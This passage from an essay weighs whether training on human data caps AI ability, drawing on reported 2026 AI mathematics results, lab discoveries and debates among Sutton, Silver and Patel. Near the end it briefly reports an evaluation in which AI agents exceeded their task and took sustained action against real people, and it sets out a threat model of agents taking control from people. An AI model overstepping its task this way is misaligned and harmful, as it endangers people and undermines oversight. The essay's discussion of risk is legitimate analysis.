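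This is strong evidence that the copying ceiling doesn't limit a system that goes on to practise, because the agents completed a proof that none of the people they had learned from could complete. It is much weaker evidence about the conceptual ceiling, since the agents worked within a programme that people had designed. It is probably also evidence against the sampling ceiling, because the starting model would almost never write such a proof in a single attempt, though nobody outside OpenAI can test that model to confirm this.

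In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that blow-up can happen with no outside force, again with heavy use of AI and a check in Lean. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that their proof follows one of the paths experts expected, so the achievement was in carrying out a familiar plan. The proof uses a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies close by.

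### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about prime numbers. Mathematicians have a good estimate of how many primes there are below any number x, and the size of its error depends on where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The hypothesis is that all of these zeros, except some that mathematicians already understand, lie on the line where the real part is 1/2.

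If no zero has a real part above σ, the estimate is off by at most roughly x^σ. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. The error could be around 10^21, or about 5% of the total, if σ is 7/8, and around 10^12 if σ is 1/2.

AI systems made three large advances on the problem in 2026, with very different amounts of guidance.

| Month | Result | Guidance from people |
|---|---|---|
| August | More than 66% of the zeros lie on the line (the previous record was about 42%) | None on the mathematics |
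| October | No zero has a real part above 7/8 | Part of a batch in which most problems got a single prompt |
| November | All the zeros lie on the line | A mathematician chose the approach |

The August result is the clearest case of a model choosing its own approach. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at proving the hypothesis. The model came up with more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about 60 other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. It failed to prove the hypothesis but found the partial result while trying. Human mathematicians then condensed the argument, and Claude worked with another employee to formalise it in Lean. Anthropic presented the result modestly, as a sign that models can take mathematicians' ideas further.

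Experts have studied the October result, OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, most closely. The proof covers the zeta function and a large family of related functions. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that it needed none and instead revealed hidden connections between existing concepts. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who pioneered some of the proof's techniques with Maksym Radziwiłł, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

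Other researchers could build on it at once. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) used it to improve the best upper limit on a number called Λ, which had been 0.2. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when Λ is zero or less. A few weeks later, Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis, which lowered the limit to zero.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of how the proof came about. The proof started from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. To find an upper limit on the number of points on a curve, Stepanov built a function that equals zero many times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point on the curve, the curve has at most 100 points.

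Whole numbers have no obvious source of such repeats. Alpöge says that finding them would be something like differentiating a whole number. He had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar setting for the full problem. Claude then proposed a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift standing in for one repeat. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain would have √X lifts, or 1,000 for the primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that this suggestion alone would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

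The work took about six weeks. Mowshowitz notes that Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with an argument OpenAI released that day, so one of the ideas behind the proof came from another AI system. Silver and Sutton hoped for this kind of data source, one that improves as the systems do, although both systems here were first trained on human text.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

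1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's library, Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Sutherland (2026) states in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof introduces no additional assumptions.

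Nobody doubts the theorem, but few people can yet judge how original the proof is. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of results and conjectures that connects number theory with the study of symmetry. That suggests a new use of existing mathematics. The neuroscientist Zador, who points out that he is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as experts can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He also recalls Tao's remark in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. The chain of theta lifts looks like such a connection.

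These judgements could change. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge's unreleased write-up runs to about 60,000 pages. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A proof this long could contain a new concept that nobody has noticed. It could also be a roundabout version of something short and familiar, and Alpöge expects other people to simplify it a great deal.

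### The 722 manuscripts

Famous successes are a biased sample. OpenAI's October 2026 release is more representative because it came from a large batch of problems. An unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly after a single prompt, and the company published 722 manuscripts. Quanta Magazine puts the number of results at 377, or about 9% of the problems attempted. The problems were open, so everyone who had tried them before had solved almost none of them.

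The manuscripts vary enormously in quality. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) says a journal would immediately reject most of them as unreadable. OpenAI had withdrawn at least three by mid-month and corrected another 12. About 42% came with a proof in Lean, but the same paper says automatic translation into Lean is unreliable. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the question people asked. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can make a hard problem easy. McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs and found them internally consistent, but this does not rule out translation errors. The Riemann proof avoids the problem because its statement was already in Mathlib.

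The release shows that a model can go beyond published mathematics without an expert guiding it through each problem. The 90% of problems it left unsolved are weak evidence for or against a ceiling, because nobody knows whether they need new concepts, more computing power or just another attempt. Specialists have examined only a few of the solutions closely enough to say how original they are. Quanta chose the quasi-Riemann proof because it stood out, and even that proof combines known ideas.

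### A counterexample few people were looking for

Human data might also limit a system by teaching it which ideas are a waste of time. A result from May 2026 is a good test of this. It concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing has nearly 2n. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed this limit.

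Few mathematicians had looked for a counterexample. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that those who did would have been unlikely to follow such a tedious route with no hint that it would work. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto said that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians. An expert scoring research plans in advance might well have given this one a low mark. The result bears on the judgement ceiling because it suggests that a model trained on experts' writing doesn't have to share their sense of what is worth trying.

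Specialists disagreed about how original the proof was. The Decoder quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar, who saw it as evidence that models can have "original ingenious ideas", while another mathematician, Bloom, found nothing fundamentally new in its geometry. Both can be right, because the proof was surprising for applying tools from algebraic number theory to a question about points on a plane. The Fields medalist Tim Gowers would have recommended the paper to one of the best journals in mathematics. If a new combination of known methods meets that standard, a system limited to such combinations could still do much of what human mathematicians do.

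The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol and which commentators first took for a mistake. DeepMind said afterwards that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo could make that estimate because it had started from human games, but it played the move because its search rated it highly. A prior that makes an idea unlikely doesn't rule it out if the system can evaluate the idea for itself.

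Two later results extend these successes well beyond number theory and fluids. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The conjecture implies two other central conjectures about waves and geometry. In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model constructed exotic four-dimensional spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. Lean has checked both main results. They are further evidence against a copying ceiling, but the papers on spheres are too recent for topologists to have judged where the key ideas came from.

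### A broken signature scheme and three laboratory findings

Finding a flaw is more open-ended than proving a given statement, because the flaw may not exist. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the model found the attack in 60 hours with about $100,000 of computing. The attack roughly halved the scheme's strength, measured in bits. For a scheme with 128 bits of security, that would reduce the work of breaking it from 2^128 operations to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

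The attack shows that a model can find something its human predecessors overlooked. But a signature scheme's behaviour follows from its mathematical definition, so finding the weakness did not require observing the physical world. Biology is a better test of whether a model can make discoveries that depend on such observation.

In February 2025, Google introduced an "AI co-scientist", a group of Gemini agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had worked out the answer over about a decade of research but had not published it. The DNA builds its own shell and picks up tails from different viruses, which lets it enter different hosts. The system took two days to produce this hypothesis and ranked it first. However, it had read a 2023 paper from the same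 team that already described the DNA taking tails from viruses. Penadés said all the pieces of the answer were in print and the system had put them together.

In October 2025, Google and Yale University reported that a language model had predicted a drug's effect before researchers tested it. They had trained the model, which has 27 billion weights, on text and measurements of gene activity in single cells. The model screened more than 4,000 drugs for one that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system only when a weak immune signal was already present. It picked silmitasertib, which researchers had not linked to this effect. In laboratory cells, the drug alone had no effect, but together with a low dose of the signalling protein interferon it increased a marker of this visibility by about 50%.

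Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, came closer to learning from experience. In May 2025 it proposed treating dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, by helping cells in the retina clear debris. People ran the experiments it suggested, and Robin analysed the data and used the results to choose the next round of drugs. It chose ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma, and the drug worked in cultured retinal cells. Robin's weights never changed, so what it learned from the experiments lasted only as long as the project's text.

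These three findings are smaller than the mathematical results, and success in a dish is far from a treatment. The bacterial case mainly shows a system combining information from different papers, which even a pure imitator can sometimes do. The drug findings go a little further, because an experiment confirmed something that no paper had stated. All three stay within the existing framework of cell biology, so they are not evidence that AI can get past the conceptual ceiling. It is also hard to know how often such systems are right, because research groups have more reason to publish successes than failures.

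### Sutton's exemption for mathematics

Sutton can set most of this evidence aside. In the 2025 interview with Patel, he said mathematics is "more like standard planning", while the empirical world has to be learned. In planning, a system already knows what each action leads to and only has to find a good sequence of them. The rules of Lean determine what each step of a proof achieves, but nobody could have worked out from first principles what silmitasertib would do to a cell.

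The distinction is real, but it also weakens Silver and Sutton's case. They list theorems first among the things they say human data cannot capture, and their leading example of learning from experience was AlphaProof. Excluding mathematics as evidence for systems that start from human data would also exclude AlphaProof as evidence for learning from experience.

Calling mathematics planning also leaves out what makes it hard, which is the number of possible proofs. If every step offered only ten options, there would be 10^100 possible proofs of 100 steps, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be vastly longer. A search that large needs a very good sense of which steps are worth trying, and in all these systems that sense began with human mathematics.

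The exemption still protects an important claim, Sutton's view of the physical world, which these discoveries leave largely untested. No mathematical proof shows that a language model can learn the results of actions that nobody has written about, such as how a particular robot's fingers slip on a wet glass. The laboratory findings don't show it either, because people chose the equipment and carried out the experiments.

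People who believe in the ceiling can also point out that text alone didn't produce these results. Frontier models practise on checkable problems before they attempt open ones, and a verifier then catches their mistakes. Even FunSearch, whose language model had fixed weights, needed a program to score its proposals. This supports Silver and Sutton's forecast that progress would come from practice with grounded feedback, but not the stronger claim that starting from human data leaves a limit that practice can't remove. And in the Navier–Stokes work, the agents probably relied on the model's own judgement until the final check.

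### Answering questions and inventing concepts

The strongest remaining argument for a ceiling is that people posed nearly all of these problems. A system might answer any question that human mathematics can express and still never invent a concept that changes which questions mathematicians ask. Around 1830, Évariste Galois wanted to know which equations can be solved with a formula. He answered by studying the ways of rearranging an equation's solutions, and this became the idea of a group, which mathematicians and physicists now use for many other purposes. No specialist has yet identified a concept of that importance in an AI proof.

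Tao thinks that concepts and understanding are the main reason to work on such problems. In September, before OpenAI announced its proof, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, and that 17 million lines of code don't meet that standard. By that definition Alpöge may not have a proof yet. But the zeros still lie on the line, so the objection shows a limit on what people have understood rather than on what a machine can find.

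Mathematicians may come to understand the Riemann proof later. Buckmaster and Alpöge described an early version of their work on fluids as the worst write-up in the history of mathematics, yet by November they and Matei Coiculescu had a readable proof that a fluid without friction can blow up with no outside force. If mathematicians can make the Riemann proof similarly readable, they will be able to see whether the chain of theta lifts is a clever use of an old tool or a new concept. It would count as a new concept if other people began using it on problems unrelated to prime numbers.

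## Attempts to do without human data

Systems that start from human data have far surpassed the people they learned from, but starting without it might have worked better, or might in future. Sutton's best-known reason for expecting this comes from the history of AI.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods that can use more computing power have repeatedly outperformed methods built on human knowledge. Researchers build in what they know, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then stalls, and the breakthrough eventually comes from search or learning on a larger scale. Sutton wrote that the two approaches can coexist in principle but usually conflict in practice, because researchers have limited time and become attached to their approach, and because built-in knowledge makes a system more complicated and harder to scale.

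The essay's main examples start with chess, where a program using massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. About 20 years later, search combined with self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn what to look for replaced programs that people had designed to find edges.

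These examples are weaker evidence against pretraining than they seem. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, evaluated positions using about 8,000 features that its designers chose, so it combined search with a great deal of human knowledge. The speech and vision systems that beat human-written rules learned from recordings people had transcribed and photographs people had labelled. Only the board games include a learner that did better without human data, AlphaGo Zero, and it had other advantages over its predecessors. Sutton also chose examples in which built-in knowledge lost, so they don't show how often it won.

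In the 2026 interview with Sequoia, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They let developers use enormous amounts of computing power, and they replaced hand-written methods in language, where those methods had lasted longest. But they learn from the internet, which is finite, and the world is far bigger than what people have stored there.

The claim that an opposing approach will supersede language models is still a forecast. In a lecture reported by The Tech, Sutton said "we just have to see" whether it will. Models that only imitated people might well have stalled by now, but developers added reinforcement learning and search, the kinds of method Sutton recommends in "The Bitter Lesson". In that essay he wants agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A pretrained model that also uses reinforcement learning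 and search can contain human discoveries and make new ones.

### Are AI companies locked in?

Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now business partner, thinks the large AI companies couldn't change course even if they wanted to. A new kind of algorithm will almost certainly do worse than a mature one at first, and Javed told Sequoia that the big labs are "so locked into a product" that they can't let results get worse before they get better.

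Frontier models still begin with pretraining, which is some evidence of lock-in. But the companies that build them have moved much of their computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning within a few years, so they can evidently change their methods when each step improves the product. Lock-in would stop them only if switching to a better approach made their products worse for a long time first, and nobody has shown that it would. Investors are also funding other companies to look for a better approach.

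Javed also doubts that anyone could simply start updating an existing language model with the algorithms he and Sutton favour, because those algorithms have to learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge. He proposes using them to train a new foundation model from scratch. His criticism is of today's weights and training methods, and it would apply equally to a network that had learned the wrong way from non-human data.

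### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed's deeper argument is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. One reason is that the world contains other agents. Two equally complex minds can't fully model each other, so neither can fully model a world that includes both. An agent therefore has to approximate, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in.

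Suppose the campus delivery robot can store only one number for its stopping distance, which is actually 1 metre on paving and 3 metres on gravel. If the robot can't learn during use, the best compromise is 2, which is always wrong by a metre. If it can learn, it might move its estimate halfway to the observed distance after every stop. When it first reaches gravel, it is wrong by 2 metres, then by 1, then by 0.5. Over ten stops on gravel, its errors add up to about 4 metres, compared with 10 for the fixed estimate. A robot that could store two numbers and recognise gravel wouldn't need to relearn anything, but under the big world hypothesis there will always be more kinds of surface than the robot can store numbers for.

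Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, express this idea mathematically. They treat the agent as a small program running inside the larger computation that makes up its world, so the world always has more capacity than the agent does. In their setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. This follows partly from how they measure success. Their experiments score an agent on how much continued learning reduces its prediction errors compared with stopping, so an agent that stops scores zero by definition. The experiments are more informative about current technology. Deep nonlinear networks, the kind behind today's AI, struggled to keep adapting, while simpler linear networks adapted better the larger they were.

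The hypothesis is a good argument for continual learning, in which a system keeps learning throughout its use, but it doesn't rule out any particular starting point. No prior, whether from evolution, human text or a simulator, can cover everything in a big world, but some will still be much better than others. Javed seems to accept this. He told Sequoia that "we can do as much pre-training as we want" and that the big disagreement is over models that stop learning afterwards.

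Sutton expects future robots to start as copies of experienced ones, but that does not settle how the first robot would start. It could start as a pretrained model, if the model could keep learning without losing what it knew. Copying would also pass on mistakes, so robots copied from one that began without human data would need continued testing against the world as much as those copied from one that began as a pretrained model.

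### Synthetic data and simulators

When human text runs short, developers can use computers to generate synthetic training data. Sutton told Sequoia that relying on this data is "just a big mistake", because the program that generates it represents a tiny world compared with the real one. It would leave out, for example, the wear in a particular robot's motors or what the person across the table is thinking.

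Javed objected that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good, and asked who would generate it if all the engineers at the big AI companies went on holiday. To teach a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, experts would first have to understand the problem well enough to generate the right examples. A drone that learned from its own flights would not need those experts.

Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, said that the newest self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, then adjust their systems for real roads, and that this works well. Javed said that large teams of engineers build those simulators, find where they differ from reality and fix them. He wants the agent to do this itself by learning a model of the world from experience and correcting it when its predictions fail. Sutton added that something unexpected will still happen once the car is on the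 road.

Huang's example shows that a human-made simulator can provide a good starting point. Javed replies that such simulators are expensive and that few problems justify the expense. But the cost is falling. In Cursor's training tasks, an AI agent already creates the exercise by deleting a feature from working code. People chose that kind of exercise, but they don't have to write each one.

### Ineffable Intelligence

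Sutton and Javed's argument also applies to David Silver's new company, which plans to train in simulations. Silver wants to build a "superlearner" that acquires everything from motor skills to scientific ideas through its own experience, with no pretraining. Huang and Lin, who invested in the company, say the system will learn "in a world built to teach it".

Silver's reasons are the same as those behind the ceiling argument. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, quotes him as saying that AI systems must "actually figure things out for themselves" to go beyond what people know. He has made this work in games, including with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that wasn't given the rules.

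Investors have funded him to try it elsewhere. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, according to Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*. By September it had hired six people with the title of cofounder. It doesn't appear to have published any technical results by early December 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how far a superlearner can get.

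A system trained without human data is still likely to absorb human knowledge from its simulator. Huang and Lin imagine a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles. In a simulator, it could find only the laws that the programmers had put there, including their mistakes, and it would have to experiment on the real world to find anything else. Mathematics is a more promising subject for such a system, because a theorem doesn't depend on whether the simulator is accurate.

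Huang and Lin also expect a superlearner to rediscover language. A group of agents might well invent a language, but the Diplomacy results suggest that it wouldn't be a human one. The system would eventually have to learn from people for them to understand its discoveries. Silver can accept that, since his claim is about where learning should begin.

### Oak Lab

On 13 July 2026, Sutton and Javed announced that they were leaving Keen Technologies, the company of video game programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab. Like Silver, they want agents that learn from experience, but they expect to need new learning algorithms first. In *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Constantin (2026) quotes Sutton calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient".

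Cole (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, and that its ultimate goal is an agent with a trillion weights that can learn and plan on 20 watts. Javed admits that this is impossible today, because keeping a trillion weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton responds that efficiency doubles about every 18 months, which is a roughly 100-fold improvement over ten years. If that rate holds, an agent that needed 2,000 watts today would need 20 in 2036, but nobody has built the 2,000-watt agent yet.

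The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. When an ordinary network learns from one new example, all its weights change a little, which can damage what it learned earlier. Sutton calls this "totally curable". Part of the cure is to give every weight its own step size, so that most weights barely move and only the relevant ones change quickly. The other part is to keep adding new units with random weights, since a network otherwise loses the variety it started with.

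Sutton published a method for learning the step sizes, called IDBD, in 1992, and *Learning to Forget* (2026) writes it out for a simple linear model. The correction to weight i at each step is the prediction error δ times the input xᵢ. The algorithm multiplies this by a step size αᵢ, and adjusts the logarithm of αᵢ by

θ × δ × xᵢ × hᵢ

where θ is a small constant and hᵢ is a fading record of recent changes to that weight. If the new correction points the same way as the recent ones, the weight has been moving too slowly and its step size grows. If it points the other way, the weight has been overshooting and its step size shrinks. With θ at 0.1, hᵢ at 0.5 and a correction of 0.4, the step size grows by about 2%. A hundred such steps in a row would make it more than seven times as large.

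Learned step sizes are one part of Sutton's larger design, OaK, which is supposed to build its own abstractions. An agent might notice a feature of its experience, such as the sound of a rattle, and set itself the task of making it happen again. It would then learn a behaviour that does this, learn what the behaviour leads to, and use that knowledge to plan. Sutton told the MIT audience in May that he couldn't show a large-scale example because OaK needs reliable continual learning, and "we don't have it yet". Two months later, Cole described the new lab as still in its earliest stages.

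Carmack's account of the work at Keen suggests that experience with many games hasn't yet given agents anything like the prior that people bring to a new one. In *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), he says that agents usually learn an Atari game from 200 million frames. At 60 frames a second, that is more than 38 days of continuous play to match what a student might manage in an hour or so. After mastering dozens of games, an agent still plays the next one "like an idiot". When it returns to an old game after learning others, it plays almost at random at first, though it learns the game faster than it did the first time.

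Keen also connected an agent to a real console, with a camera pointed at the screen and motors moving the joystick. The hardest part was reliably reading the score, which supplied the reward. Human choices can therefore remain in a system that has never seen human play, since people designed the game and its score rewarded the agent for what they considered success.

Carmack favours learning from experience, but he doubts that an agent without stored data could learn diverse tasks over several days, which is close to what Oak Lab is attempting. He is also wary that pretrained models might "subsume" traditional reinforcement learning. He would test such a model by having it learn carefully in an environment that did not appear in its training data.

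### Learning rules discovered by machine

Evolution gave animals a learning algorithm, which pretraining doesn't replace. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a system that searches for one automatically. A teacher network takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input, and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. In the inner loop, agents use these targets to learn to play games. In the outer loop, training changes the teacher so that its agents earn more reward. The finished teacher can then train new agents without further changes.

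The idea had worked on a small scale before. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) found a rule in toy environments that carried over to Atari games. The rule developed its own alternative to a value function. The 2025 version matched or beat the best rules people had designed. On 57 Atari games, its typical score was nearly 14 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. It also worked on games it had not trained on. Agents trained with the rule learned to predict things no designer had specified, such as when a large reward was coming.

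This is closer to evolution than pretraining is, because the outer loop produces a way of learning rather than knowledge of any particular game. But the strongest version learned from 103 games whose design and scoring people had chosen, and a learning rule that works for such games may not work in a laboratory or a kitchen. Junhyuk Oh, who led the work, now runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable.

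In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tried to replace the human-designed games with random ones. In each, one network with random weights determines how the game responds to the player's actions. The reward depends partly on matching a strategy from a second random network and partly on a third network's score for the next state. Gaspard trained a teacher on 16 of these games and used it to train new agents on six human-designed games. The table compares these agents' average scores with those from DQN (a standard human-designed algorithm), Disco103 (the rule DiscoRL learned from 103 games) and the untrained teacher.

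| Game | Untrained teacher | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN did better than the untrained teacher in all six human games, so random games can teach something about learning that carries over to human ones. It still did worse than DQN in all six. Gaspard used only 225 million steps of experience, compared with about 34 billion for the 57-game version of DiscoRL, and completed only one run. More training might close the gap with DQN, or the random games might be too similar to one another.

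Even this approach depends on human choices. Gaspard designed the form of the rewards and kept only games in which a standard algorithm could learn to beat simple patterns of action. Some such filter is probably unavoidable, because nothing can be learned in most random worlds. Evolution had no designer, but it took place under the laws of physics and among competing animals.

### Pretraining on data that no person wrote

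Researchers have also tried pretraining language models on patterns generated by simple programs, a method known as procedural pretraining. They hope a network can learn to copy, remember and follow nested structure before it is trained on any human text.

In 2025, Michael Hu, Jackson Petty and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on artificial strings of matching brackets before training it on ordinary language. It needed 33% fewer tokens overall to reach the same loss on ordinary language as a model trained on 1.6 billion tokens of text alone. In 2026, Liangze Jiang, Zachary Shinnick and colleagues found that when models trained first on procedural data, which is generated by algorithms and made up 0.1% of their training data, they reached their usual loss with 55% of the web text, 67% of the computer code or 86% of the mathematics.

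*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) used richer patterns, generated by cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid in which each cell repeatedly updates according to its neighbours, and here the update rules were small random neural networks. Training first on 164 million tokens of these patterns improved later language modelling by up to 6%. This helped more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. The attention layers transferred best to language.

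These results support Karpathy's idea that pretraining teaches both facts and a way of processing information, and that the two can be partly separated. They also suggest that human text is an inefficient way to teach the processing. But the models were small, and all of them were later trained on human data. Cellular automata contain nothing about Paris or library cards, so a model trained only on them would still face a cold start on most useful tasks. Researchers also choose which patterns to use by how much they help with human text, so human data is still part of the outer loop.

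### Human data as fossil fuel

Sutskever, Silver and Patel have all compared human data to fossil fuel. In a talk in December 2024, Sutskever called data "the fossil fuel of AI", because there is only one internet and developers had nearly exhausted it. Silver uses the comparison to argue for learning from experience, which he likens to a renewable fuel that an agent can keep producing for itself.

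Patel uses the comparison with fossil fuels to defend pretraining. In an essay written after his interview with Sutton, he argued that nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without a cheap and plentiful fuel in between. Using coal and oil was therefore not a mistake, even though they will run out. Human data could play the same part for agents that learn from experience.

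Patel, Silver and Sutskever all accept that human data will run out. Patel would still start with it, while Silver is trying to build AI that learns from experience without it. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that the next step might be reinforcement learning, a new recipe for pretraining or something else.

The comparison leaves out the important fact that training on a book doesn't use it up. The supply runs out only in the sense that a model learns less from each further reading. Silver can therefore try to do without human data and still add it later if he fails, and a company that starts with human data can start over without it. The lock-in that Sutton and Javed describe, in researchers' habits and their employers' products, could make the choice hard to reverse.

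## What the dispute means for the danger from AI

A limit on what AI can learn might also restrict the harm it can do. The worst outcomes that AI safety researchers worry about involve agents that outperform people at almost everything and pursue their own aims. Someone can agree that such agents would be dangerous but argue that today's methods won't produce them.

### The sceptical argument

Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

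1. An AI agent could take control from people only if it can learn from experience, because it would meet opponents and situations that no text describes.
2. A system that starts from human data can't learn from experience well enough, or its abilities level off near human level.
3. Today's leading AI systems all start from human data.
4. So today's methods won't produce an agent that could take control.

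The comparison with evolution is a reply to the claim that a pretrained model can't learn from experience. If pretraining gives a model part of what evolution gives an animal, reinforcement learning can build on it, as it did when OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent to use websites. The sceptic can fall back on the ceiling claim, which is that a pretrained model can learn from reward but won't get far beyond people by doing so. The mathematical results of 2026 make that hard to defend wherever a reliable verifier exists. The sceptic has a better case on physical work, where there is little evidence either way, and on continual learning.

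Even if the argument were sound, it would rule out danger only from today's methods. Sutton told Patel in 2025 that digital intelligence or augmented humans will inevitably succeed people. Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence are trying to build the kind of learner that is dangerous according to the first premise.

### Why near-human agents could still do harm

An agent doesn't have to be cleverer than people to be dangerous, because a company or a criminal can run thousands of copies. In 88 hours, 10,000 agents, the number in OpenAI's largest Navier–Stokes group, can do up to 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years' work for a person working 2,000 hours a year. The copies can also share whatever one of them learns. Patel has argued that people overlook these collective advantages, which don't depend on each agent's intelligence.

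AI agents have already caused trouble at their present level of ability. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity test at the institute in which agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests of this kind until it had tightened controls on internet access and begun monitoring the tests as they ran.

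A ceiling would still make the worst outcomes less likely. Agents no better than skilled people would struggle to defeat institutions that employ many skilled people and have AI systems of their own.

### Why Patel now expects superintelligence sooner

Patel used to be closer to the sceptics. In June 2025 he called continual learning a huge bottleneck. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he wrote that developers' approach of training models on checkable tasks would be "doomed" if they were close to a human-like learner, because such a learner could pick up skills like using Excel on the job and there would be no point in building them in beforehand.

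Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel has not concluded that models now learn as people do. He still thinks they lack basic learning abilities and are worse than people at almost everything. His argument is that AI research may not require those abilities:

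1. Models have become extremely good at well-defined problems whose answers can be checked.
2. Much of AI research consists of such problems. For example, a researcher can test a new training method by measuring the model's loss on text it has not seen.
3. Progress in AI has needed little new theory. It comes largely from persistence and from combining known ideas, which is also how models have succeeded in mathematics.
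4. Better learning methods tend to be useful far beyond the task that prompted them. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve translation.
5. AI systems that are good only at AI research could therefore produce successors that are good at everything, including learning.

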